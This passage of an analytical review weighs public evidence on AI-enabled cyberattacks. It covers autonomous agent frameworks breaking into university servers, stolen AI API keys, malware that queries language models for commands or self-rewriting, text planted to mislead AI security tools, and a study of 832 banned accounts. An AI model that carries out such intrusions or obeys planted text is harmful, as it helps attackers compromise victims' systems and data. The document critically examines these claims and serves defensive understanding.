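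These exposed panels are valuable evidence because they let outsiders read what an operator asked for and what the agents did, a record that previously only an AI developer was likely to have. Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, describes a panel that Amazon's investigators found. The operator, whom Amazon links to China, had given Cairn a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told it to gain control of a machine.

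At one university, the agents spent about 16 hours attacking one server and more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations on others, without success. They then found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and went from mapping the program to placing files on the server in about 11 minutes. The operator stepped in for one session, to send the agents into a second university's network.

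Many human intruders would have given up long before the agents found that flaw, so the case suggests that an agent can make up for poor judgement with persistence if nobody notices a day of failed attempts. It also supports Google's claim about unattended attacks better than the published accounts of exploit_agent do, because Amazon could follow the agents from one failure to the next. The campaign began on 8 September, the day Google reported that it had seen no fully autonomous pipelines in use.

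However, publishers mean different things by full automation. Cisco Talos writes that it has seen these frameworks automate the whole attack chain, but in the same article it predicts that they will probably become able to move through networks and steal data autonomously. Anthropic describes agents that already did both.

### Stolen access to AI

An agent that works for days can use a lot of computing power, and several groups made their victims pay for it. When the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates found API keys for AI models in a victim's systems, they switched to using those keys. They used one for about three weeks, including to break into a French retail chain. Anthropic points out that a stolen key can also be resold, and that using it makes the attack look like the key owner's activity.

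A Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, attacked AI companies after earlier attacks on hotel booking and financial platforms. It had taken about 26 gigabytes of data from one earlier victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The group then got an AI vendor's automated testing system to reveal the vendor's keys for several AI providers, and used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in four days. Its goal was to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed and the group never entered Anthropic's systems.

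Another group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but passed customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers.

Google's investigators saw victims billed for fraudulent charges. According to Matthews, some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and the worst cases reached $1 million in total. In one intrusion that SecurityBrief describes, the attacker enabled a victim's AI services and requested a higher GPU quota to keep the work going.

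A developer has a record to investigate when attackers use its model through a stolen key, but not when they run an open-weight model themselves. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a group linked to China, of running open-weight models inside victims' cloud systems. If more groups do this, developers' reports will cover a smaller share of AI-driven attacks.

### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

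Most of the attackers in Anthropic's report seem to have been fairly skilled, so its cases don't establish the claim in one of its headings that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". GTG-20006 probably works for an intelligence service. GTG-10007's known members were studying computing, and one had worked at a security company. GTG-50020 had a history of intrusions. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates left passwords for their own systems exposed, but building a pipeline to search 1.8 million apps takes more than a beginner's skill.

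Of the attackers in these cases, the activist is the most likely to have been unsophisticated. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into advanced threats, but doesn't describe this activist's training or any earlier attacks. The activist built a custom scanner to find exposed keys and managed a team of agents. They may have relied on Claude for the skill to do this, or they may have been an experienced programmer.

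It also depends on what "sophisticated" means. Anthropic itself writes that the attacks were "familiar" and relied on methods such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, similarly told reporters that attackers in the November cases were mostly targeting known flaws, only faster and at greater scale. The activist's WordPress flaw and GTG-10007's research are partial exceptions, although finding a new flaw is different from inventing a new kind of attack. Most of these operations seem sophisticated in the amount of work and coordination involved, which used to require a team.

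The cases therefore support the narrower claim that one skilled person or a small group can now do work that once needed many people. Rodrigue Le Bayon of Orange Cyberdefense predicted something similar in 2025.

Public frameworks are better evidence for Anthropic's broader claim. Cairn's operator supplied little more than a list of addresses and a goal, which a beginner could have done, and left the control panel open to anyone on the internet. But someone still had to install the framework, connect it to a model and know what to do with a compromised server.

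Anthropic writes that skill no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack. If so, some of its own attributions are weaker. For example, it attributes GTG-20006 to Russia partly because the group's tradecraft is consistent with Russian state espionage. The choice of targets is now probably better evidence than the quality of the tools, because AI can improve a criminal's malware without giving the criminal a motive to steal a Ukrainian official's email.

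### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's evidence for its three kinds of uplift is uneven.

| Type of uplift | Anthropic's best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One stolen token led to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | How long the same attackers took before they used AI |
| Scale | One activist pursued 42 targets; one affiliate took data belonging to about 200 organisations | How many they could have reached with ordinary scripts |
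| Depth | Spies analysed a stolen drone system; the activist built a searchable database of personal information | A definition of depth, or any way to measure it |

Anthropic gives specific figures for speed but no baseline. A skilled intruder who finds a key with broad access can sometimes take over a system quickly without AI, so three hours is impressive only if similar attacks used to take much longer. Anthropic could have compared the affiliates' times with those of earlier ShinyHunters operations, which are well known.

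Some of the scale also has little to do with AI. A simple script can download apps, and the affiliate used an existing scanner to search them for passwords. The 200 organisations lost data because they were all customers of the same software company, and a thief who broke into that company by hand would have found the same data. Claude probably helped by working out how to extract and sort the data, which is slow work for one person. The activist's 42 targets are better evidence that AI increased the scale, because each had to be explored separately.

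Depth is the least clear of the three, but Anthropic seems to mean getting further into a victim's systems and more out of the stolen data. The activist's search engine is a persuasive example because it did more harm than unsorted files would have, and one person built all of it. But Anthropic doesn't estimate how long that person would have needed without Claude.

Anthropic defines uplift as extra harm, but in all three cases it mostly reports activity, such as records copied and hours taken. It doesn't say whether any of the affiliates' victims paid a ransom, or how much the spies' thefts harmed Ukraine.

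### What outsiders can verify

In September, Anthropic partly addressed the complaint that outsiders couldn't check its report on GTG-1002. It published indicators of compromise for most of its new hacking cases, so any organisation can now search its own records for signs of these groups.

The other half of the complaint still applies. Anthropic didn't name the victims, and an address in a victim's records can show that an intrusion happened but not that an AI agent chose the next step. Claims such as "nearly all of the work" rest on session records that only Anthropic holds. Several more accounts from the same investigators won't settle the matter for readers who doubted Anthropic's account of how GTG-1002 divided the work between people and Claude. The exposed Cairn panels are more useful to these readers because Anthropic had no part in finding or interpreting them.

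Google's claims about exploit_agent have a similar weakness, since the number and names of the victims are not public. On the day Google announced the attack, it also promoted its own AI defence product in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), and Hultquist said that defenders would have to "embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind. Google's commercial interest may explain why it declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" based on a system with an undisclosed number of victims. That interest is a weaker reason to doubt that investigators found the system, particularly as Amazon had evidence of agents breaking into a university with almost no human help.

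## Malware and exploit code said to involve AI

A security company with a copy of recovered malware can analyze its code and run it on an isolated machine, without relying on an AI developer's account of a private session. Many of the files are on VirusTotal, where researchers at competing companies can study the same copy.

A file seldom shows who used it, against whom, or how well it worked. A program on VirusTotal may come from a victim, a criminal checking whether antivirus products recognise it, or a researcher testing an idea. Investigators usually need other evidence, such as traces from a victim's network, to tell which.

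### Malware that AI wrote and malware that queries AI

Reports of "AI malware" mix two kinds of program, which xorlab's *From Vibe Hacking to Agentic Threats*, drawing on a conference talk by security researcher Candid Wüest, calls AI-generated and AI-powered malware. A person writes AI-generated malware using a model as a programming assistant, and the finished program needs no AI to run. The ransomware that GTG-5004 sold is an example. AI-powered malware contacts a language model while running on the victim's machine and acts on the reply.

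AI-generated tools can look ordinary to victims. COINBAIT, which Google found in November 2025, looks like any other phishing site. Its fake web pages imitate a cryptocurrency exchange and collect passwords. Criminals probably built it with Lovable, an AI coding platform.

AI-powered malware seems much rarer. Arctic Wolf, a security company, searched malware collections for signs of AI between February 2025 and February 2026 and found 22,331 files. Roughly 8% of them, or about 1,800, appeared to contact a model while running. Much of this use was primitive, such as making up names or messages. There are probably far fewer separate programs than files, because one developer may upload dozens of slightly different versions.

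### How malware queries a model

AI-powered malware gets some of its instructions from a model while it runs, whereas ordinary malware contains them all. It carries a plain-language request and sends it to the model over the internet, usually with an access key that the attacker has stored in the file. The malware then runs the code or commands that the model returns. The request might be for commands that list the computer's hardware, a new version of the malware's own code, or a decision about what to do next.

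Malware that requests instructions from a model while it runs could help an attacker avoid detection. Many antivirus products look for known features in a file, and they can't find malicious instructions that haven't arrived yet. The model may also word its reply differently each time, so two victims may not receive the same code. Google thought that one malware family's requests would probably not look malicious to someone who saw them without the rest of the program. For the same reason, the model may not refuse them.

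However, dependence on an outside model is a weakness. *AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025) quotes David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro as saying that such malware is "distinctly more prone to failure". It stops working if the provider cancels the key, the victim's network blocks the connection, or the model refuses or returns faulty code. Sancho added that a connection to Gemini is itself a warning sign on a network where nobody uses it.

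An attacker could avoid these problems by running a model on the victim's computer, but capable models are large and need a lot of computing power. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* found no confirmed case of malware that ran its own model on a victim's computer.

### The five families of November 2025

When Google announced a "new operational phase" of AI misuse, it listed five malware families (groups of closely related programs). Attackers had used three of them on victims, but only two of those queried an AI model.

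PROMPTSTEAL is the strongest case. In June 2025, Google found APT28, the Russian group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, using it against Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported the same malware in July under the name LAMEHUG. In *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, Markovic (2026) calls it the earliest known sample of AI-integrated malware.

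PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image generator. While the victim was using it, the malware queried Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight Chinese model, through the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The model returned commands for gathering information about the computer and copying documents. PROMPTSTEAL ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers.

These are routine tasks, and APT28's programmers could surely have written the commands themselves. Using AI to write them may have given the malware fewer recognisable features, but Google doesn't report whether PROMPTSTEAL escaped detection more often than the group's other tools, or what it stole.

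QUIETVAULT steals the credentials that software developers use for GitHub and npm, two services for sharing code. It then searches for more secrets using any AI tools already installed on the victim's machine, so the attackers don't need their own key to an AI model. Google observed QUIETVAULT in real operations but did not say how many victims there were.

The third family used on victims, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a machine. It contains text meant to mislead security products that use AI, but Google doesn't describe it as querying a model itself. Some tricks of this kind may have come from the security industry. According to Markovic, Cisco Talos traced one to an instructor who teaches security testers, and found the same trick in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use in attacks.

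PROMPTFLUX was the most ambitious design. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite the program's entire code every hour so that antivirus products wouldn't recognise it. But the author had switched off a self-updating function in another version, and Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device or network. Its file names suggested that financially motivated criminals were behind it, though Google did not identify them.

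Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reported that Google had found the first known use of AI-powered malware in a real attack, and presented PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL together as malware that changes its behaviour mid-attack. Google had no evidence that PROMPTFLUX, the one designed to rewrite itself, had been used in an attack. PROMPTSTEAL had been used against real victims, but Google's detailed account of it doesn't mention self-rewriting. Google made the two easy to confuse by describing them together in its key findings.

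The fifth family, PROMPTLOCK, did not come from attackers at all.

### How PROMPTLOCK proved to be a university prototype

In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware. As the program ran, an open-weight OpenAI model wrote code that could search a computer's files, copy some of them and encrypt them. ESET found the program on VirusTotal, not in an attack, and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that ESET knew nothing about the program's origin except that a user in the United States had uploaded it.

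The user belonged to a research team at New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral student and lead author on the team's paper, told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded the program during final testing. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the team had not clearly marked the program as academic, and it didn't work outside the laboratory. The team called it Ransomware 3.0 and had built it to show that a language model could carry out a ransomware attack from start to finish, including a personalised ransom demand.

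NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned where the samples came from two days after announcing them. ESET added a note to its article on 3 September, but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is a reasonable description of the code, but many readers had taken it as a claim about criminals, which it is not.

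iTnews wrote that ESET had taken the prototype for working ransomware made by malicious actors. This is too harsh, because ESET had told CyberScoop from the start that the code looked unfinished. But the caution got less attention than the discovery. Raz thought that coverage had spread so widely because people presented the program as "in the wild", the industry's phrase for malware that real attackers use.

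Two months after ESET's correction, Google included PROMPTLOCK in its list of five malware families, under the heading "Threat Actors Developing Novel AI Capabilities". Google described it as experimental and a proof of concept but didn't mention that it came from a university. A reader could easily mistake the university project for evidence of what criminals were doing.

PROMPTLOCK is useful evidence of capability because it shows that a freely available model could handle the main steps of a ransomware attack in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that attackers had tried this. Even with the program itself, ESET's specialists couldn't tell whether a criminal or a doctoral student had written it.

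### Families reported in 2026

HONESTCUE, which Google found in September 2025 and reported in February 2026, is a small program that installs other malware. It has Gemini write the code for this, then runs that code without saving it to disk. One account had uploaded many slightly different versions to VirusTotal, perhaps to test them against antivirus products. Google inferred from these uploads, and from the author's use of the chat service Discord for testing, that a single person or small group with limited technical skill was working on a proof of concept.

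In May, Google described HONESTCUE as malware that has Gemini disguise the malware's code. In February, Google had said that HONESTCUE differed from PROMPTFLUX in this respect. The May description closely matches PROMPTFLUX, so Google probably confused the two.

PROMPTSPY attacks Android phones. ESET found it first and reported that it used Gemini to keep itself running. The malware sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe. Google examined the malware and found that the operator could change the goal, so the same method could serve many other purposes. Operators can also replace a blocked Gemini key remotely, which removes part of the weakness Sancho described.

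Some of PROMPTSPY's most harmful functions don't need AI, such as recording how a victim unlocks the phone and making the uninstall button stop responding. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official app store and reported no victims.

Malware usually receives commands from a server the attacker controls, which defenders try to find and block. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, September 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that works without such a server. It prompts four commercial AI models to choose its next step, such as stealing data or ensuring it survives a restart, and follows the majority. Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco Talos, calls this fully autonomous control.

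Markovic reports that the models choose from a fixed menu, which limits their autonomy. An ordinary program could make the same choices with a few simple rules. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed CLOSEDQUORUM's use against victims. A month later, Cisco Talos reported seeing another AI-integrated control system, NIK C2, in the wild.

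| Family | Who found it | Model queried | Known use | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | Google and CERT-UA | Qwen2.5-Coder | Used against Ukraine | Two separate reports |
| QUIETVAULT | Google | AI tools on the victim's machine | Used on victims | Many antivirus products detect it, but this doesn't confirm its use |
| FRUITSHELL | Google | None described | Used on victims | The code is public, but its use rests on Google's account |
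| PROMPTFLUX | Google | Gemini | Experimental | Outside experts also thought it was unfinished |
| PROMPTLOCK | ESET | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | Research prototype | Its authors at New York University |
| HONESTCUE | Google | Gemini | Probably a proof of concept | None that Google cites |
| PROMPTSPY | ESET | Gemini | No victims reported by Google | Google examined it separately |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Fetterman, for Cisco Talos | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | Not confirmed | None for its use |

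### A new phase, or crude experiments?

Several researchers thought the 2025 samples were unimpressive. Marcus Hutchins pointed out that PROMPTFLUX has no method of its own for evading antivirus software and requests one from Gemini. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, told O'Flaherty that Gemini has no such method either, so PROMPTFLUX doesn't work.

Gee was right about PROMPTFLUX in the state Google found it. But a model doesn't need to understand an antivirus product to change a file enough that the product no longer recognises it. Keeping the rewritten program working and hiding what it does once it runs are harder, and Google gave no evidence that PROMPTFLUX could do either.

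Critics also said that the samples were easy to detect. Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 told O’Flaherty that more than a third of leading scanners recognised PROMPTLOCK and more than half recognised QUIETVAULT. The PROMPTLOCK figure is weak evidence because the program had been well known for three months by then. Raz told CyberScoop that PROMPTLOCK had evaded all major antivirus products when the team uploaded it.

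Sancho expected the strategy to fail because Google had already disabled the malware's Gemini keys. He described all the samples as calling Gemini, but PROMPTSTEAL did not, so Google could not have stopped it by disabling those keys. PROMPTSTEAL was the only family Google had linked to a state group.

Google had made many of the critics' points itself. In the report that announced a new phase, it called this type of malware "still nascent" and some of the techniques experimental. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told O'Flaherty that the findings were mostly experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical". In a short announcement published the same day as the report, Google (2025) wrote that attackers were "experimenting with" AI-enabled operations, while in the full report it wrote that they were "deploying" AI-enabled malware.

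Attackers had deployed PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, so the stronger word was accurate for those two. But two malware families are weak evidence of a new phase of AI misuse, particularly without a count of victims or any sign that querying a model made the attacks more successful. Three months later, Google itself wrote that these experiments had not led to "revolutionary paradigm shifts".

SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) was less restrained than the February report it covered. It used HONESTCUE as its example, although Google thought HONESTCUE was at the proof-of-concept stage. The article also quotes Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, who dismissed the report as "poorly orchestrated PR" for Google's AI and objected to sensational conclusions about AI's power in hacking. That objection applies more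 to the article's headline than to Google's report. Kolochenko also warned that Google might be liable for damage done with its models, which weakens his claim that the report was PR.

Scholes (2026) interviewed Hutchins and another researcher at the security company Expel for *AI malware*, and reports that the most widely shared claims about AI malware don't hold up. The two researchers think AI-generated malware is real, but that defenders can detect it and attackers still need expertise to make it effective.

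### How much AI malware reaches victims

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried to measure how often such malware reaches real computers. Unit 42 collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and looked for them on its customers' machines. It found 12, all of which its products had blocked. Most of the rest were research code, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

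This is good evidence that a count of samples on VirusTotal greatly overstates the threat, but weaker evidence about the families that Google reported. Unit 42 published the study in August 2026, but its customer data ends in June 2025, before CERT-UA reported PROMPTSTEAL. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as querying a model while running. It also searched for exact file fingerprints, so it would have missed any copy whose code had changed, and programs like PROMPTFLUX are designed to change their own code.

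Most of the 12 were versions of the FunkSec ransomware. Several researchers think its developers wrote it partly with AI. Unit 42 took the speed of development, seven versions in six days, as a sign of AI use. This is weak evidence, since a programmer testing small changes can produce seven versions in an afternoon.

Antivirus products that look for known features had detected nothing in 39% of Arctic Wolf's files when the company collected them. But some of the files could never have worked, and a broken program may give a scanner little to find. Arctic Wolf doesn't say how many of the undetected files worked.

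The two companies disagree less than their figures suggest. Both found that malware can be detected by its behaviour, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Arctic Wolf tested some of its samples in a laboratory, and its own product blocked most of them before they could start. Both companies sell the kind of protection they found effective, but their reasoning is still sound. Ransomware has to encrypt files, and a product can watch for that without recognising the code. Unit 42 had written in March 2026 that it saw no meaningful shift in attackers' capabilities from AI.

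### Telling from code whether AI wrote it

Investigators can find the request in the file when malware queries a model, but if AI only helped to write the program, they have to infer this from the code's style. Arctic Wolf looked for long comments that read like a tutorial, numbered lists of tasks, section headings and emoji. People also write code this way, especially beginners who learned from tutorials.

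Some clues that AI wrote the code are much stronger. Arctic Wolf found citation markers in the middle of working code, of a kind that DeepSeek's chatbot inserts when it searches the web. A person is very unlikely to type those by hand. Google found large blocks of harmless code, probably camouflage, in CANFAIL, malware that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. The blocks are labelled in comments as doing nothing, and a programmer would be unlikely to label code meant to hide something. LONGSTREAM, which was used in the same kind of intrusions, also contains filler, including 32 checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time.

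These clues reveal only careless users, because anyone can delete the comments. The number of files investigators find is therefore a minimum, and clumsy work is probably overrepresented among them. Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of its files to known attackers. AI also makes attribution harder, because a state group and a petty criminal who use the same model may produce code in the same style.

### The zero-day of May 2026

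Google's best-known inference of AI use from coding style concerns a script that could get past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. The script exploited a zero-day, a flaw the tool's makers didn't know about. Google found the script while investigating prominent criminal groups that were planning to attack many organisations at once. It told the makers about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack. There are no known victims, and Google did not name the tool or the criminals.

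An attacker would still need a valid username and password to exploit the flaw, according to TechRepublic's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Build Zero-Day Exploit*, so it was less powerful than "zero-day" may suggest. But criminals can buy stolen passwords in bulk, and two-factor authentication is meant to stop them from logging in with a password alone.

Google had no record of an AI session, but it had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. It pointed to the script's teaching-style comments, textbook formatting and detailed help menus. The script also included a severity score that Google believes a model made up. Security specialists use severity scores, from 0 to 10, to rank known flaws.

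AI probably wrote the script. The best clue is the invented score. A flaw that nobody has reported has no official score, and a criminal has no obvious reason to rate one in a private attack tool. Public descriptions of flaws usually include a score, so a model trained on them could easily have added one. The style would fit almost as well if a person wrote a working script and had a model tidy it up and add the comments. Google gives no error rate for judgements of this kind. But many programmers were using AI by 2026, and it would not be surprising if these criminals were too.

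The script's style is very weak evidence of whether AI found the flaw, because someone could have discovered the flaw by hand or bought it, then asked a model to write the script. Google therefore relies on a separate argument about the type of flaw. The tool's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the tool's own security rules. Standard automated tests would tend to miss this because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. Language models are good at working out what a developer intended and noticing the contradiction.

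That makes discovery by AI plausible. The argument rules out the standard automated tests, but a person could also have found the flaw by reading the code. Google may have unpublished evidence, but what it has published better supports high confidence about AI's role in the script than in the discovery. Anthropic's records of GTG-10007 are better evidence that attackers use AI to search for unknown flaws, because they show the search itself.

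Nothing in the script shows that the criminals needed AI, and Google doesn't claim that they did. They were prominent groups working together, so they probably had skilled members or the money to hire some. A Cisco Talos study of how attackers use AI found that their existing skill greatly affected what they could achieve. Novices could create malicious tools, but with limited success.

Google does make a claim of this kind about APT45, a North Korean group, in the same report. APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test ways of exploiting them, and Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance". Google could see what those prompts were and how many APT45 sent, but for the zero-day it had only the finished script. That script would look the same whether AI had saved an expert some time or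 done something the criminals could not do themselves.

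## Scores and counts from 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts, published for Anthropic, gives a broader picture of misuse than case studies can. Its best-known finding is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. Either a rapid change in how attackers use AI or better detection alone could have produced this rise.

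### How the accounts became data

Anthropic banned the accounts over the year to March 2026, after finding them through investigations and automated safeguards. Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity, picked out the techniques mentioned in the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

There are about 17 of these observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so each technique was probably counted about once per account, however often the user relied on it. If so, a criminal who asked one question about stealing passwords would add as much to the total as one who had Claude steal them for a month.

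One attacker can also have several accounts, although Guru and colleagues call the accounts "actors". The malware developer in OpenAI's ScopeCreep case opened a new ChatGPT account for every conversation. Unless Anthropic merged linked accounts, a group that came back after each ban could appear in the count several times.

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts.

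| Part | Points | What it covers | Who or what grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical sophistication, links to known threats, attempts to avoid detection | Claude grades sophistication; threat intelligence supplies some of the rest |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How much the model could help with the requested harm, and how risky the interface is | No grader named; agentic coding tools and programmatic access score highest for interface |
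| Impact | 0 to 30 | Actual or potential consequences | Automated safety classifiers and human investigators |

"Vulnerability" usually means a weakness in the victim's systems, but here it means the model's potential for misuse.

Claude grades a user's sophistication from the user's prompts and tool use. But in an agent session, Claude does much of the tool use itself, so a novice whose agent builds good custom tools could look like an expert. Guru and colleagues don't report whether human specialists would have given the same grades.

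Risk formulas traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead, because they want to notice dangerous accounts even when one part is missing. One of their examples, a criminal who has used Claude to write working malware but has no known victim, would score zero under multiplication.

Adding the points together has a drawback, which the study acknowledges. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a rise in scores doesn't show that more attacks succeeded. For example, an account with 25 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact would score 55, well above the study's average of 46.8, although nobody has been harmed.

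Few of the accounts rated "medium risk or higher" were above medium. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which used 793 of these accounts, puts fewer than 1% of them, or at most seven, in the high or critical categories. Nearly all of the increase from 33% to 56% must therefore be a shift from low risk to medium.

### What the accounts used Claude for

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, and few used it to move around inside a victim's network.

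| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening security products | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, almost ten points above the sample average. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted a high score so well. They conclude that the riskiest attackers use AI for hands-on work in a victim's network as well as for preparation.

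The low figure for lateral movement may partly reflect when Anthropic banned the accounts. Attackers normally write malware before using it, so a ban at the writing stage ends the record before any lateral movement. Some users may also have asked for help inside a network and been refused, or preferred to do that part themselves. The 6.5% fairly describes what Anthropic saw, but attackers may want this kind of help much more often.

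Of the 832 accounts, 80% misused Claude Code. Claude Code is mainly a programming tool, and the most common use was writing malware, so it doesn't follow that four in five of these attackers had an agent running their intrusions. The figure may also be too high for banned hackers in general, because Guru and colleagues selected accounts for having enough detail, and Claude Code sessions leave a fuller record than ordinary chats.

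### The weak link between skill and risk

Guru and colleagues also asked whether more skilled users had higher risk scores. Because skill is part of the score, they removed it and compared skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in graded skill would account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

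The study also found that the number of techniques was a poor guide to risk, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic's explanation is that AI can now do highly technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves.

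That may be right, but the correlation would be weak for other reasons too. If Claude's grades are often wrong, the errors would partly hide any real relationship. The sample also contains only people whom Anthropic caught, so it may leave out skilled attackers who are careful. This could make skill look less dangerous than it is. There is also no comparable figure for attackers without AI. Beginners with ordinary hacking toolkits might also try nearly as many techniques as experts, but do them badly.

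Guru and colleagues removed the skill grades from the score to check whether they strongly affected the results. The six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed. Claude assigned those grades, so this is reassuring about its role as a grader. However, the check doesn't test the other parts of the score, and skill is only one of several things that share the 35 points for threat.

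### Could better detection explain the rise?

The difference between 33% and 56% is too large to be due to chance if the two halves of the year contributed similar numbers of accounts. But both figures cover only the accounts Anthropic caught, and readers want to know about all the accounts attackers used.

Suppose that in each half of the year attackers have 1,000 accounts, 300 of them higher-risk. Suppose also that in the first half Anthropic's detectors catch 20% of the lower-risk accounts and 23% of the higher-risk ones, so a higher-risk account is 1.15 times as likely to be caught. Anthropic then bans 140 lower-risk accounts and 69 higher-risk ones, and higher-risk accounts make up 33% of the bans.

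Anthropic then improves its detectors. They still catch 20% of the lower-risk accounts but now catch 59% of the higher-risk ones, so a higher-risk account is 2.97 times as likely to be caught as a lower-risk one. Anthropic bans the same 140 lower-risk accounts as before but now bans 178 higher-risk ones. Higher-risk accounts now make up 56% of bans, and total bans have risen by half, even though the attackers have changed nothing.

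The same 56% could also come from a real change in misuse, or from a mixture of the two.

| Hypothetical period | Higher-risk accounts per 1,000 | How much likelier detectors are to catch them | Higher-risk share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 300 | 1.15 times | 33% |
| Second half, only detection changes | 300 | 2.97 times | 56% |
| Second half, only misuse changes | 525 | 1.15 times | 56% |
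| Second half, both change | 400 | 1.91 times | 56% |

The starting figure of 300 doesn't matter much. For any constant true share of higher-risk accounts, their chance of entering the study, relative to other accounts, has to grow about 2.6-fold to raise their share of the study from 33% to 56%. That is a big change for six months, but it needn't come from detection alone, because accounts also had to have enough detail to be included. It would be enough if, relative to other accounts, higher-risk accounts became 1.6 times as likely to be caught and those caught became 1.6 times as likely to have enough detail.

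Changes in detection could also have hidden part of a real increase. If Anthropic had mostly got better at finding minor offenders, those accounts would have made up more of the bans, lowering the higher-risk share. Improving detection equally for every kind of account would not have affected the share.

Better detectors might also have raised the scores directly. According to Verizon, Anthropic's signals for rating risk include the "number of detection hits". An account that set off three alarms in the spring might set off six in the autumn for the same behaviour, and Anthropic could then rate it as riskier, so the share could rise even if Anthropic caught the same kinds of people. This would matter most if many accounts were just below the line between low and medium risk.

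Anthropic's total bans show how much such counts can vary. These totals cover every kind of violation, and hacking is probably a small part of them. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The next two updates of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) report 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

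The number of bans clearly doesn't measure the amount of misuse. Bans fell by more than a third and then grew about 16-fold within a year, and it is hard to believe that misuse of Claude did the same. Claude gained users, and Anthropic may have enforced its rules more strictly or faced people who opened accounts in bulk. Anthropic's description of the bans also changed, from only violations of its usage policy in August 2025 to include its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves in the 2026 updates. None of this shows that detection caused the rise in the study.

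### The case for a real shift

Guru and colleagues acknowledge the detection problem but still think that attackers changed, because more of them were asking for help with work inside a victim's network, which only a much smaller group had done before. In the second half of the year, the researchers saw users with low and moderate skill go beyond preparation and use Claude in live operations. More specialised users were building tools for breaking in and for controlling compromised machines.

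The techniques moved in the same direction. Searching for accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool and malware development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. An attacker usually needs to be inside a network before searching it for accounts, so this pattern fits a move from preparation to live attacks.

But better detection would explain the shift equally well. If Anthropic had become better at spotting activity inside networks, its sample would contain more account searches and a smaller share of phishing. Changes in banned users' techniques can't show whether the bans are representative, because those changes are measured only in the accounts that were banned.

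Anthropic was changing its safeguards during the study's second half, which ran until March. It wrote in its September 2026 report that it had strengthened them after each hacking case it disrupted from December 2025 onwards. Later comparisons will also be harder, because Anthropic has used the study's results to update the classifiers that look for the highest-risk users. The next study would probably find a larger share of such users even if their number had not grown.

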